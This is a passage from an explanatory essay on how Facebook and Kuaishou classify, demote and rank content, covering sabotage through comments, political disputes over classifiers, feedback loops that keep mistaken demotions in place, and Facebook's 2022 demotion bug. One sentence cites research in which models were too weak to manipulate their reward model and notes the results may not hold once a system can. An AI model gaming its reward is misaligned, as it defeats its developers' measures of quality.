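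Two people familiar with the discussions told the reporters that Facebook's policy team was responsible for this limit. The team had found that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the head of integrity, disputed that account. He said using the classifier on pages could unfairly punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that bad actors could reduce a page's reach by spamming it with toxic comments.

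Rosen's fear seems reasonable, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the classifier flags a post if at least 30% of its comments are hateful. If a small page's post has 50 comments, 2 of them hateful, opponents could get it flagged by adding 19 hateful comments. If a large page's post has 5,000 comments, 200 of them hateful, they would need to add about 1,860. The small page is much easier to attack, even though 4% of the comments on each post were hateful to begin with.

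Facebook could have ignored comments from accounts that had never interacted with the page. That would have made sabotage harder, but it would not have answered Rosen's other objection, because followers' hateful comments would still count against the publisher. Whether they should count depends on what the ranking is meant to achieve. One publisher may provoke hatred deliberately while another attracts it with an accurate report on immigration, and the comments may look the same.

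Both accounts could be true, since the policy team may have worried about the political effect while Rosen worried about sabotage. The same kind of disagreement arose over "correct the record", a tool that would have notified users who had interacted with false news. The reporters' sources said that policy executives vetoed its expansion because it would disproportionately notify people who had shared false stories from right-wing sites. Rosen said it hadn't worked as well as the company had hoped.

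An uneven effect doesn't by itself show that a classifier is unfair. If it flagged 300 right-wing posts and 100 left-wing ones, and raters confirmed 80% of both, the difference would come from the posts. If raters confirmed only half of the right-wing posts but still 80% of the left-wing ones, the classifier would be wrong much more often when it flagged right-wing posts. Roose and colleagues don't report these figures, so their article doesn't show which explanation was right.

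Secrecy offers some protection against gaming. Facebook officials told The Verge that they hoped to explain more about how demotion works but feared that this would help adversaries (*A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content*, 2022). Creators and political opponents can actively manipulate a quality model. The models that Gao and colleagues studied were too weak to manipulate their reward model, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold when a system does so.

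### Why a mistaken demotion can last

If a platform wrongly promotes a dull video, many viewers skip it or give it low survey ratings, which helps to correct the mistake. If the platform wrongly demotes a good video, few people see it. At Kuaishou's response rate, a video with a million views gets at most 100 survey answers, and the same video with 95% fewer views gets at most five. Few viewers will report the demoted video either, so a system that uses viewer reports to choose which videos to rate may never send it to a rater.

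Fan and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in advertising, where the model is trained only on ads that won an earlier auction but has to choose from a much larger pool. A recommender can also make it hard for videos without a history to get noticed. When Kuaishou sent all requests from one group of users to OneRec-V2, likes, follows, comments and forwards rose by between 9.6% and 29.2%, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. A quality score did not cause the drop, but a demoted video lacks data just as a new one does.

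A platform can keep collecting data by showing the original ranking to a small random group of users, much as Facebook did in its two-year experiment with fewer quality terms. This group is more useful for judging the policy as a whole than for finding particular videos that were wrongly demoted. If it contains 1% of users, a video that would have had a million views gets about 10,000 from the group. That is enough to measure clicks, but at Kuaishou's rate it would produce at most one survey answer. The platform also has to keep showing these users material that it believes is harmful.

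Appeals can correct individual mistakes if creators know that their videos were demoted. The platform could notify them and send appealed videos to a new panel of raters. But creators appeal only when they think a score is too low, so successful appeals would help the platform identify harmless videos it had demoted, but not misleading ones it had missed. If it retrained its model mainly on those appeals, it would still need raters to review randomly chosen videos to find the misleading ones.

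### Facebook's broken demotions

Accurate labels don't help if the ranking fails to apply them. In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. According to an internal report obtained by The Verge, the system was supposed to suppress posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had repeatedly found to be spreading misinformation. Instead, it showed those posts more widely, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

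The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the problem on 11 March 2022. Facebook had also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The internal report called the problem a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed as much as half of all views of the feed to potential "integrity risks".

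Meta's spokesman Joe Osborne confirmed the bug but said it had no meaningful, long-term impact on the company's metrics. He said demotion had worked inconsistently on five occasions, with small, temporary increases in internal measures. Content that met Facebook's threshold for deletion was not affected. He later said The Verge had "vastly overstated what this bug was", according to The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022).

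The two descriptions can both be true. Exposing half of all views to a potential risk does not mean that half of them contained anything harmful. Neither description gives the repeat offenders' actual share of views, but if it were normally 0.5%, a 30% increase would raise it to only 0.65%, which Meta could call small and a fact-checker could call serious.

The bug had been in the system since 2019 without a noticeable effect, so testing the software at installation might not have revealed it. A platform could instead check every day that a sample of posts marked for demotion reaches fewer people than similar unmarked posts. That would find a broken demotion sooner, but Facebook's engineers still needed about five months to fix the bug after they noticed the surge in October.

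People outside the company could not have run even that check. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told The Verge that bugs were inevitable in such a complex system and asked, "How would we even know?" Facebook could publish monthly figures on how much each type of demotion reduces views. Outsiders could then see a sudden failure, and creators would learn very little about how to avoid demotion.
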